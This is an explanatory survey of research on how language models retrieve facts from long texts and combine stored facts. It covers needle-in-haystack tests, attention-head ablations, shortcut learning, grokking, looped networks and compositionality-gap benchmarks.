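Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 16 one-hop questions correctly with the longest haystack, so it could find the needles there. It also answered all 16 two-hop questions correctly with the shortest haystack, so it had the necessary knowledge about the food and could draw the inference. With the longest haystack, it answered only 6 of the two-hop questions correctly, most likely because it could not find a sentence about a vegan when the question mentioned only Brandade.

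A long text may also make it harder for a model to use a sentence it has already found. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* cites *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) for the finding that accuracy falls with length even under perfect retrieval. Lower accuracy on longer texts therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to find the sentence.

*UNREAL* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing prompts with the same amount of text. Each prompt contained the needed passage plus either random passages or passages returned by a search for text relevant to the question. Scores on NoLiMa were lower with the search results, and the gap grew as the number of passages increased. The required inference did not change, so the extra errors presumably came from attending to the wrong passages.

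Asking models for citations is a more direct check. A model that cites Stuart's line but names somebody else has failed to make the inference, while one that cites an irrelevant line has probably failed to find the evidence. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues also inserted the missing background fact, so the text contained both premises. GPT-5 cited the sentence about the character in 95.1% of cases and the background fact in 98.6%. Sonnet 4.5 cited them in 64.6% and 21.4%.

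The figure of 21.4% does not mean that Sonnet usually overlooked the background fact, because a model that already knows that Brandade contains fish may not cite it. To test for this, Banerjee and colleagues replaced the background fact with a false one, such as that black coffee contains milk, and told the models to answer from the text only. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2% on average, and by about 16 points for Sonnet 4.5. The models therefore relied partly on memory for the background fact. The 69.2% may overstate how often they used the false statement, since a model could have answered correctly by naming the only character with a dietary restriction.

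Banerjee and colleagues also tested the search by itself. They ranked all 5,671 lines of a million-character haystack by relevance to each question and counted how many top-ranked lines a system would have to fetch per question to always include the evidence.

| Search method | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words (BM25) | 307 | 1,061 |
| Comparing vectors that represent meaning | 104 | 920 |
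| Reordering the results with a trained language model | 1 | 149 |

Word matching performed worst, as expected. The trained model ranked the right line first for every one-hop question, so the needles were not unreasonably obscure. The two-hop results are less comparable because those questions required two inserted sentences. Even irrelevant wording affected the vector search. Removing "he" from the sentence about the vegan slightly raised its similarity to the question for most of the names tried.

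In its longest test, *HeadMem* had to cut out the middle of the text to fit the model's input limit, and the needle survived in only 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the model could not have found the needle or inferred anything from it, so failures in those cases were not errors of retrieval or inference.

### Heads that match and copy

Attention heads may explain why shared words help so much. These are small components of a language model that let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Suppose a model has to continue this record:

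Justin: father Jeremy, brother Jaxon. Justin: brother …

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a trace of the token before it, so the position of "Jaxon" carries a trace of "brother".
2. At the final "brother", the induction head looks for a position with that trace and finds "Jaxon".
3. The head copies "Jaxon", which makes it the most likely next word.

The answer is right, but the head needs no information about what a brother is. It would work equally well on nonsense words. Now suppose the record is worded differently:

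Jeremy: sons Justin, Jaxon. Justin: brother …

The word "brother" does not appear earlier in the text, so the model has nothing to match it to. The name "Justin" does appear earlier, but it is followed by a comma, so copying the next token would not help. The answer is still in the text, but the model has to work out that two sons of the same father are brothers.

Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice, such as A B C D E A B C D E. At the second B, an induction head should attend to the first C. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses sequences of N = 1,000 tokens and defines the induction score as

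I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1)

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the sum runs over the repeated tokens except the last. In the short example N is 5 and the second B is at position 7, so the formula counts its attention to position 3, the first C. A perfect induction head would score 1. In eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

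Retrieval heads do something related over longer distances, copying the tokens of an answer out of a long text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual score as the share of the answer's tokens for which the head attends most strongly to that same token in the passage that contains the answer. A head that does this for three tokens of a four-token answer scores 0.75. According to the paper, this score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

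### Switching heads off

A high score shows only that a head behaves like a copier. To test whether the model depends on the head, researchers disable it and measure what the model can no longer do. Bayram disabled 87 of the 1,024 heads in OLMo-2-7B, chosen because they attended to the needle, and accuracy on the passphrase questions fell from 100% to 0%. Disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

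The heads that matter for NoLiMa are partly different. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that a head can attend to one word and make another more likely. For example, it can attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a sentence about a character named Yuki and raise the probability of the answer "Yuki". They therefore scored each head by how much its output raised the correct answer's logit when it attended to the needle, minus the same effect from an equal amount of other text.

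They tested the resulting choice of heads on 800 NoLiMa questions with short haystacks, using ROUGE-L to measure how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact. It scored zero with the top 50 heads by the new score disabled, but 0.292 with 50 heads chosen for literal copying disabled. The model could still do arithmetic and recall which country a city is in, so the loss was specific to reading from the text.

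To check whether disabling any heads that promote the right answer would lower performance, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that promoted it mainly from text outside the needle. This made almost no difference. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling 20 heads chosen only by where they attended hurt performance more than disabling the 20 chosen by the new score.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separated copying by form from copying by meaning. The researchers recorded one attention head's output as the model read a repeated phrase, then inserted it into a run without the earlier occurrence. If this made the next random token more likely, the head copied single tokens. If it made a later part of a word more likely, such as the "ax" in "waxwing", the head was probably carrying the whole word.

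They then disabled each group of heads in Llama-2-7b. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and supply synonyms. Disabling the heads that copy whole words impaired translation and synonyms but not literal copying. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. The roles of the two groups were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

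Language models can therefore retrieve by meaning as well as by matching tokens, so rewording a question does not stop retrieval entirely. But recognising a synonym is much easier than working out that two sons of one father are brothers, and these experiments did not test whether the same heads help with that kind of inference.

Induction heads are also only part of the explanation. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues in which removing induction heads eliminated most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. In *Reading Without a Reader*, however, disabling the single strongest induction head had a clear effect in some small models but little in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP in the same layer, the part that processes each position separately, did at least as much damage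 as disabling the head.

### Why training can favour shared words

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. If shared words predict the answer in most examples, relying on them reduces the loss quickly, even if the model has not learned to infer anything.

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and "yes if the words match" is right in 95 of 100 training examples. With the standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, guessing at 50% costs ln 2 = 0.693 per example. A model that follows the cue with 95% confidence has an average loss of

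−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) = 0.199.

The cue has removed 71% of the loss without any inference. The five exceptions now account for about three quarters of the remaining loss, because the model is confidently wrong about each of them. Further training can therefore push the model towards a better method, provided it can learn one from so few examples.

McCoy and colleagues showed the effect of such a cue in 2019 with a test called HANS. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. In the data researchers usually used to train models for this task, fewer than 0.1% of examples contradicted the cue.

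Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, used the HANS pairs with high overlap to measure how much a model relies on the cue:

overlap reliance = accuracy where the cue is right − accuracy where the cue is wrong.

After one pass through the training data, the smaller version of BERT was right on 97.3% of pairs where the cue gave the right answer and on 3.6% of pairs where it gave the wrong one. Its overlap reliance, the difference between the two, was therefore 93.7 percentage points. The table gives both accuracies, in percent, after one pass and after six.

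| Model | One pass, cue right | One pass, cue wrong | Six passes, cue right | Six passes, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 97.3 | 3.6 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT, larger | 91.1 | 27.6 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 99.4 | 9.7 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 99.8 | 81.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Larger models and models trained for longer relied less on overlap. This change barely showed in accuracy on the ordinary test set. The smaller BERT's accuracy there rose only from 83.8% to 84.5% while its overlap reliance fell from 93.7 to 18.5.

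A low overlap reliance can be misleading, though, because a model that guesses at random also scores zero. After six passes, the smaller BERT averaged 53% over the two groups, barely above chance. It had largely stopped using the cue but had not learned a good replacement. The larger RoBERTa averaged 96%, so it clearly had learned one.

The improvement was much smaller on a second task, deciding whether two questions with nearly the same words mean the same thing. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have different meanings. After six passes, the larger RoBERTa was right on only 23.9% of the pairs where the cue was wrong. On a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, larger models did better, but longer training made almost no difference.

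Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn better from rare examples because of their pretraining. They found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were only 4% to 8% better than the smaller ones at predicting the words of probable sentences, but 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. This is indirect evidence, since a model can predict the words of an improbable sentence well without being able to infer anything from it.

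## Models trained from scratch to combine two stored facts

To answer a NoLiMa question, a model takes one premise from the text and the other from its weights. For a question with no text, such as where Justin Bieber's father was born, it must take both from its weights. This is hard to test on an ordinary language model because its training text may have stated the answer.

Some researchers train a model from scratch on facts generated by a program. They know which facts the model has seen, how often and in what form, so it cannot have memorised the answer to a question they left out. If the facts are random, the model also cannot guess answers from names. In most of the experiments below, the model has stored both facts in its weights and must answer directly, without first writing out the bridge entity. Combining facts in this way is called latent reasoning.

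### Four kinds of two-hop question

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, generated a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 outgoing links, which makes 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer, the standard type of network for language models, with a design like GPT-2's. The training data contained each fact by itself and 273,600 two-hop examples. Each example included a starting entity, two relations and the final answer, but not the bridge entity.

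The two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts, the "combined" facts. The model saw the other 5%, the "isolated" facts, only by themselves. A two-hop question can therefore pair combined and isolated facts in four ways.

Suppose Ana's mother and Dan's teacher are the same person, Berta, who works for Corin Steel and was born in Ostmere. The facts about Ana's mother and Berta's employer are combined facts, so each appears in some two-hop training examples, but never in the same one. The facts about Dan's teacher and Berta's birthplace are isolated facts.

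| Question | Answer | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs Ana's mother? | Corin Steel | Combined | Combined | 100% |
| Who employs Dan's teacher? | Corin Steel | Isolated | Combined | Over 80% |
| Where was Ana's mother born? | Ostmere | Combined | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Where was Dan's teacher born? | Ostmere | Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

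The model could not say where Ana's mother was born. It could say where Berta was born when asked directly, and it could work out that Berta was Ana's mother, since it used that step to find Berta's employer.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) devised this four-way test in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* and narrowed down the cause. They stopped using certain facts as second steps in the training examples but kept them as first steps. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as second steps, while its other answers did not suffer. Practice in combining a fact with others is therefore not enough if the fact always comes first. The model also learned sooner to use a fact as a second step if it had often appeared there.

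### Grokking

Both experiments build on *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which used a graph of the same size. Its model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 training steps. Up to that point, accuracy on new pairs of combined facts had never exceeded 9.2%, and it came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers use the term grokking for improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data.

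Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much a model has to store. A model that memorises every training example must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, a total of 313,600 items. A model that combines facts must store at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. A model learns to memorise sooner, but training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner, as this explanation predicts.

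It also predicts that the proportion of two-hop examples matters more than their number. With 18 two-hop examples per combined fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new pairs before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay. A larger graph with the same proportion made no real difference. But accuracy on pairs of isolated facts was still zero after two million training steps.

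A later reply, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), disputes part of this account. It found that a model uses the same internal path for combined facts before and after grokking, and that grokking only connects more of the memorised facts to that path. It also found that grokking and a mechanism for combining facts can each develop without the other. These experiments used a network that reuses its layers, which may explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. Either way, a sudden late rise in accuracy is not reliable evidence that a model has learned to infer.

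### Why the order of the layers matters

A transformer processes its input one layer at a time. To see what each one contributed, Zhang and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer into a probability for every possible next symbol, as if that layer were the last. By layer 5, the state at the first relation clearly indicated the bridge entity. From layer 6 onwards, the final answer became more probable at the second relation.

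When the question is simply where Berta was born, the network works as follows:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up Berta's birthplace and find Ostmere.
2. Layers 6 to 8 pass "Ostmere" to the output.

When the question is where Ana's mother was born, the upper layers have a different job:

1. Layers 1 to 5 look up Ana's mother and find Berta.
2. Layers 6 to 8 have to look up Berta's birthplace.

Only the lower layers store Berta's birthplace, and they have already run by the time the network identifies her. The upper layers have learned to output a birthplace that has already been looked up, but not to look one up. They can look up Berta's employer, because the two-hop training examples made the network store a second copy of that fact in the upper layers.

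Zhang and colleagues used a patching test to explain why an isolated fact can still serve as the first step. They took a two-hop training question and replaced the network's layer-5 state for the bridge entity with its state for the same entity from another fact. In the example, they would replace the state for Berta as Ana's mother with the state for Berta as Dan's teacher. If the network still answers "Corin Steel", it represents Berta in much the same way in both cases. Early in training, these swaps usually failed. Swaps from combined facts began to work as accuracy rose on new pairs of combined facts. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy rose on questions like the one about Dan's teacher. Replacing the state with random noise hurt accuracy, so the network did depend on that state.

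Finding the bridge entity inside a network doesn't show that the network can use it. Ye and colleagues could read the entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases with combined facts while their model still failed on nearly all new two-hop questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests of the upper layers. They first checked how well a linear map, multiplication by a fixed matrix W, could predict the final state from an earlier one:

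h₈ ≈ W h₅

where h₅ and h₈ are the states at the last relation after layers 5 and 8. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions. This fits the idea that the upper layers only pass on a finished answer to a single-fact question. But the formula uses the state at one position only, so it was bound to do worse when the network had to fetch Berta from another position.

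In the other, more direct test, the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from passing information from the first relation to the second in two-hop questions, and accuracy fell almost to zero. For single facts, stopping the same layers from passing information from the subject to the relation made little difference. The model could therefore complete a fact about Berta without these upper layers passing information from her name to the relation.

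The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the supposed cause. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 further on the isolated facts, supplied as internal states instead of symbols. The extra training included no new two-hop examples, but accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed.

Wang and colleagues' results on a different task also fit this explanation. They trained a model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is older. This also requires two stored facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once. The model learned to compare people whose ages it had seen only as isolated facts.

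The model also succeeded in a harder version of the task, in which the training data never stated some people's ages and only compared them with other people's. It correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of these people, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and it had inferred most of the missing ages. This is a clear case of extrapolation from facts stored in the weights.

If each lookup depends on the previous one, longer chains should need more layers. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found this in small models trained on two-, three- and four-hop questions. The layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, while the training data required grew exponentially. Introducing the material in a planned order reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

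### Networks that reuse their layers

A looped network runs the same layers more than once. In the one Zhang and colleagues built, four layers process the question and then their own output. A fact stored in those layers is available on both passes, so the network can identify Berta on the first and look up her birthplace on the second.

They tested the idea on two network designs, using both the invented graph and ordinary-language questions from Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of question.

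| Network and data | Both facts combined | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama design, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 design, Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama design, Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

These are large improvements on a score of almost zero. Their exact size is less certain, since the paper elsewhere reports 80% for the looped network when the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are. The difference may be due to depth, since a smaller version that ran two layers twice got about 10% with two isolated facts, and deeper versions did better.

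The Wikidata results are unlikely to come from guessing common answers. For each pair of relations, Zhang and colleagues limited any single answer to at most a fifth of the chains. The model was also trained from scratch, so it had no earlier training data about these people.

Reusing the layers seems to work because it forces the network to represent an entity the same way wherever it appears. In the looped network, the state for a bridge entity entering the second pass had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state for an entity named in the question. In the ordinary network, the similarity between the same layers was about zero.

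*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also found that looped networks could combine isolated facts, using a graph of the same size and the same number of two-hop examples. It attributes this to the shared weights. However, *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that ordinary looping does not fully solve the problem. The bridge entity was often readable after the first pass, but in a form unlike its embedding, the list of numbers that represents an entity named in the input. Inserting the correct embedding between passes, with no further training, nearly closed the gap between combined and isolated facts.

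### Whether a fact must be practised in combination

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in ordinary language. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university and three other attributes, and gave everyone one friend and one enemy. They then tested models with questions such as when somebody's closest friend was born. They split the people into two groups, with each person's friend and enemy drawn from the same group as that person. The pretraining text included two-hop statements about one group but only single facts about the other.

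After this pretraining, the researchers trained the models further on questions about 75% of the first group and tested them on everyone else. They tried nine kinds of additional text. The best mixture gave 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about the remaining members of the first group. Accuracy for the second group was 1% or 2% with every mixture, and a network with a Llama design showed the same pattern. With one mixture, that network correctly answered 99% of single-fact questions about the second group but 1% of the two-hop questions.

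Accuracy stayed at 2% when the only additional text was statements that named the friend before giving the friend's birthday. It rose to 54% in sentences and 71% in triples with statements that, like the questions, left out the friend's name. But these statements also covered people in the test, so the models may have recalled some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% for both groups, as one would expect if they are right.

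Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can do this kind of reasoning about an entity only if it saw the entity in combined statements during pretraining. This is too strong as a general rule, because looped networks can use isolated facts as second steps. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary eight-layer network to do the same by changing only how they presented single facts.

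Venuto and Venuto found that a network's ability to combine two facts depended on the relation's position in the input. In the question "Ana, mother, birthplace", the relation "birthplace" comes third, but in the single fact "Berta, birthplace" it comes second. They therefore also trained the network on a second version of each single fact, with a meaningless placeholder that moved the relation to third place. Without this change, accuracy stayed near zero on pairs of isolated facts, which never appeared in a two-hop example during training. With it, accuracy on these pairs eventually reached 100% on a small graph of 200 entities.

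When the researchers varied the method, the network failed if only the isolated facts had the placeholder. It succeeded only in part when some of the isolated facts lacked it, and it learned nothing about two-hop questions when all two-hop examples were removed. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process both sets of facts in the same way. This is still a hypothesis, and the layer-order explanation does not obviously predict that effect, since the lower layers could have kept doing the whole lookup. But the result shows that the usual failure comes from the training data as well as the network's design.

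### Training to predict every word

Most of these experiments train the model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every word. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two methods in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They generated two separate graphs of 500 entities each, then trained small networks on 5,000 single facts from each graph and 10,000 two-hop sentences from the first graph only. They tested the networks on two-hop questions about the second graph, whose entities had never been bridge entities in training.

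An ordinary looped network, an eight-layer transformer and the DiscoLoop design never got more than 1.2% of these questions right with either training method. Zhang and Chen therefore built Baton, a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as an embedding. When trained only on answers, its best version reached at least 98% in all six runs and stayed close to that level. When trained on every word, its average accuracy peaked at 78% then fell to 49%, with final results ranging from 14% to 86%.

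The decline is strange because the network still stored both facts. It correctly answered all questions about single facts in the second graph, and in nearly all runs it still identified the bridge entity for at least 86% of the test questions, but it went wrong in the second step. Part of the problem was that many words in a sentence are unpredictable. After "Ana's mother's", the next word could be any relation that Berta has. When Zhang and Chen replaced the actual next word with the exact training frequencies of all possible words, the average peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterwards for reasons they could not explain.

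Zhang and Chen's results seem to contradict the success of looped networks in the other studies. The most likely reason is the number of two-hop examples. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 per combined fact, while Zhang and Chen used two in their main experiment and four in another. Zhang and Chen's ordinary looped network also answered fewer than a third of new questions about the first graph, so it had barely learned to combine facts. Its failure on the second graph is therefore weak evidence about whether looping helps once a network has learned to combine facts.

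In another version of Baton, Zhang and Chen passed the bridge entity on as an ordinary internal state instead of an embedding. The first pass still identified the right entity for at least 99.9% of the test questions, but the network answered almost none of them correctly. This supports the finding in *DiscoLoop* that the second step depends on receiving the entity in a familiar form.

### Two-hop questions at 8 billion parameters

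In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained much larger models from scratch on ordinary web text. The study includes 64 training runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens per run. Its two-hop test gives the birth years of three people and introduces three more, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model must then complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group.

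Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When a prompt stated the birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time, so the extra step caused the difficulty.

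This test puts both facts in the prompt rather than in the weights, so it is not directly comparable with the others. A missing copy of a fact in the upper layers therefore cannot explain the failure.

| Study | Largest model | Training text | Location of both facts | Two-hop accuracy without practice on the tested facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmim and colleagues | 774 million parameters | Biographies of 100,000 invented people | Weights | 1% to 2% |
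| Zhang and Chen, best looped network | About 3.4 million | 20,000 invented sentences | Weights | 78% at peak, 49% at the end |
| Allen-Zhu | 8 billion | 1 trillion tokens, mostly from the web | Prompt | About 50%, where guessing gives 33.3% |

Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that models that fail to combine stored facts can still combine facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's results show that models can fail at both, at least when they are this size and have had only pretraining. Qin and colleagues' experiment with family relationships suggests that scale matters, since the models that could combine two facts in a prompt had more than roughly ten billion parameters. Allen-Zhu also expects that larger models may learn to do this. Allen-Zhu's test is harder than Qin and colleagues' in one respect, because its prompt contains three competing chains instead of one.

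### Facts in reverse

Some language models have trouble even with an inference from a single stored fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that training on "A is B" often fails to teach a model that "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned that Justin's brother is Jaxon may be unable to say whose brother Jaxon is. By contrast, the older link-prediction programs reversed facts so easily that it inflated their scores on FB15k.

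He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Large-Scale Knowledge Base*, further trained four pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters on 46 million Wikidata triples. They tested reversal on 1,050 triples whose inverses were not in the training data. As training went on, the models recalled the original triples more accurately but hardly improved on the inverses.

The models did better at combining facts. To test this, He and colleagues wrote eight rules, such as inferring a book's language from the language its author speaks, and tested the models on 1,200 conclusions missing from the data. Accuracy improved at first but then levelled off while the models went on memorising the premises. Some of the improvement may not come from inference, because these models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text and might guess a book's language from its title.

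The reversal curse probably has a similar cause to the failure with isolated facts, in that the model can use a fact only in ways that training has encouraged. Training a model to complete "Justin's brother is" teaches it a lookup that starts from Justin, but doesn't require it to store one that starts from Jaxon.

Models can use stored facts more flexibly when only the wording changes. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise invented facts in which a meaningless symbol stood for a relation such as "mother". They then showed it half of the facts again as ordinary questions, all with the same wording. Average accuracy on ten other wordings rose from 36% to 76%, and the model could also answer in other languages. This shows that the model had not tied the facts to one sequence of words, but it isn't extrapolation,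 because each fact had appeared in training.

### From invented facts to large language models

Deployed models, like small networks, often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately, though the cause may not be the same.

Ordinary text may combine facts too rarely for a model to learn the method in this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found that grokking requires more than about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact, but a well-known set of questions based on Wikipedia has only about 0.5. To get enough examples for their Wikidata test, they selected a densely connected region around 100 people. However, ordinary text often mentions related facts close together, and Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that this might have the same effect as their two-hop statements.

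The training is also unusual. Zhang and Chen's networks went through their small training set 3,000 times, whereas large models generally see most of their text once or a few times. Most of the small models also train only on answers, and Zhang and Chen's results suggest that this can determine whether a model keeps or loses an ability.

Other simplifications seem to matter less. Most of the invented entities have one-token names. When Wang and colleagues used two-token names, the model took longer to learn but still succeeded with combined facts. Larger versions of their model learned faster but did not get better at isolated facts, and Karmim and colleagues found no improvement between 124 and 774 million parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

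The successes are therefore easier to interpret than the failures. If a small network combines two isolated facts, its design and training are sufficient for the task, but a network that fails might have succeeded with different data, more layers or another way of presenting the facts.

There is some direct evidence that results from small models carry over to larger ones. Allen-Zhu used invented tasks and models of under 100 million parameters to predict which network designs would do better, and several of those predictions held at up to 8 billion parameters. The predictions about multi-hop reasoning could not be checked, because the large models all did too badly on the two-hop test to reveal any difference between designs.

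## Tests of whether pretrained models infer or follow word associations

Ordinary language models answer many two-hop questions correctly, but their training text is so large that it is hard to tell whether they inferred the answers or followed word associations. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It can infer the answer from the facts that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles held the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so her name must often appear near "United States" in the training text, and a model that had learned only this association would give the same answer.

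Asking the same question about Emma Stone can distinguish the two explanations. Stone is also an American actress, but she was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Summer Olympics, so the answer is South Korea. A model that follows the association would answer "United States" again and be wrong. If a benchmark contained only questions like the one about Johansson, a model that infers the answer and a model that follows the association would both answer every question correctly.

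### The compositionality gap

A model can also miss a two-hop question simply because it doesn't know one of the facts. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues set such cases aside. They looked only at questions for which a model knew both single facts, and called the share it still got wrong the compositionality gap:

gap = both single facts right but combined answer wrong ÷ both single facts right.

Suppose a model states both facts correctly for 80 of 100 questions and gives the right combined answer to 60 of those 80. Its gap is the share of the 80 that it misses, which is 20/80, or 25%.

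Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models with 18 kinds of two-step task, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. Each question came after ten solved examples. The smallest model they studied in detail, a version of Llama 3 with three billion parameters, had a gap of between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. They compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each:

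| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons in writing first) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasons in writing first) | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and the gap did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. These models are all out of date. The figures are also weaker evidence about relational facts than they seem, because one of the four tasks was arithmetic and another was to translate a word's opposite into Spanish. A word can have several valid opposites, and a model that chose one missing from the answer key would have widened the gap.

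The measure has a more basic weakness as a test of inference: shortcuts make the gap smaller. If 20 of the 60 right answers in the example above came from associations like the one between Johansson and the United States, the model may have combined facts in only 40 of 80 cases. A small gap is therefore good evidence of inference only if the questions can't be answered through shortcuts.

### Questions that associations cannot answer

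In 2024 researchers built a test to meet that condition. They removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, such as most questions that start with an American actress and have the United States as the answer. They also removed questions that a model could guess because one answer was especially common or because part of the question pointed to it. The filter can't be perfect because the training text of most leading models is secret.

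The models had to answer the remaining questions without writing out any steps. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models combined two facts they knew in 80% of cases. When it was a year, as in the Olympics question, they did so in only 5%. The same model could therefore appear to reason well or badly depending on which questions the test included. Newer models have since scored higher.

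Using invented facts excludes shortcuts more reliably. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but without chain of thought they did no better than chance at combining two facts learned separately. They could, however, combine an invented fact with a real one.

The last result is more interesting because no training text can have linked an invented person with the answer, so the model must have used the real fact as one step of an inference. It also suggests that tests with two invented facts underestimate what models can do with ordinary knowledge. A real fact usually appears in the training data in many forms and contexts, whereas the model learns an invented one from brief extra training. Similarly, the small networks trained from scratch often could not use a fact as a second step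 if they had seen it only by itself.

### Frontier models without written steps

A set of questions from early 2026 chains together real facts that have little to do with each other. For instance, a question might be which element's atomic number equals Mozart's age at death. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is bromine, and hardly any text can have taught a model to associate Mozart with bromine. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always chose the most common one would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately.

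In some prompts, the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network can presumably use the extra computation it does when processing them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with added numbers | Three hops | Three hops, with added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
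| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The much older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. No model did clearly better than chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are a little less certain than the others because the model has no setting that turns off its written reasoning. The tester instead discouraged written reasoning and counted any reply that contained it as wrong. The tester estimated a slightly under 10% chance that the scores were badly inflated.

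Missing knowledge does not explain these scores. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single facts correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing first. Without writing, it did worse than Opus 4 on two-hop questions, so it missed more than two thirds of them. Reasoning in writing therefore reduced its compositionality gap on the same facts from very large to close to zero.

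In one variation, the prompt included tables of the necessary facts, such as a list of prizewinners by year. When the prompt also repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The model could evidently follow a chain when it could match words in the prompt, a task well suited to copying heads. It had trouble when it had to retrieve one fact from its weights to know which fact to retrieve next.

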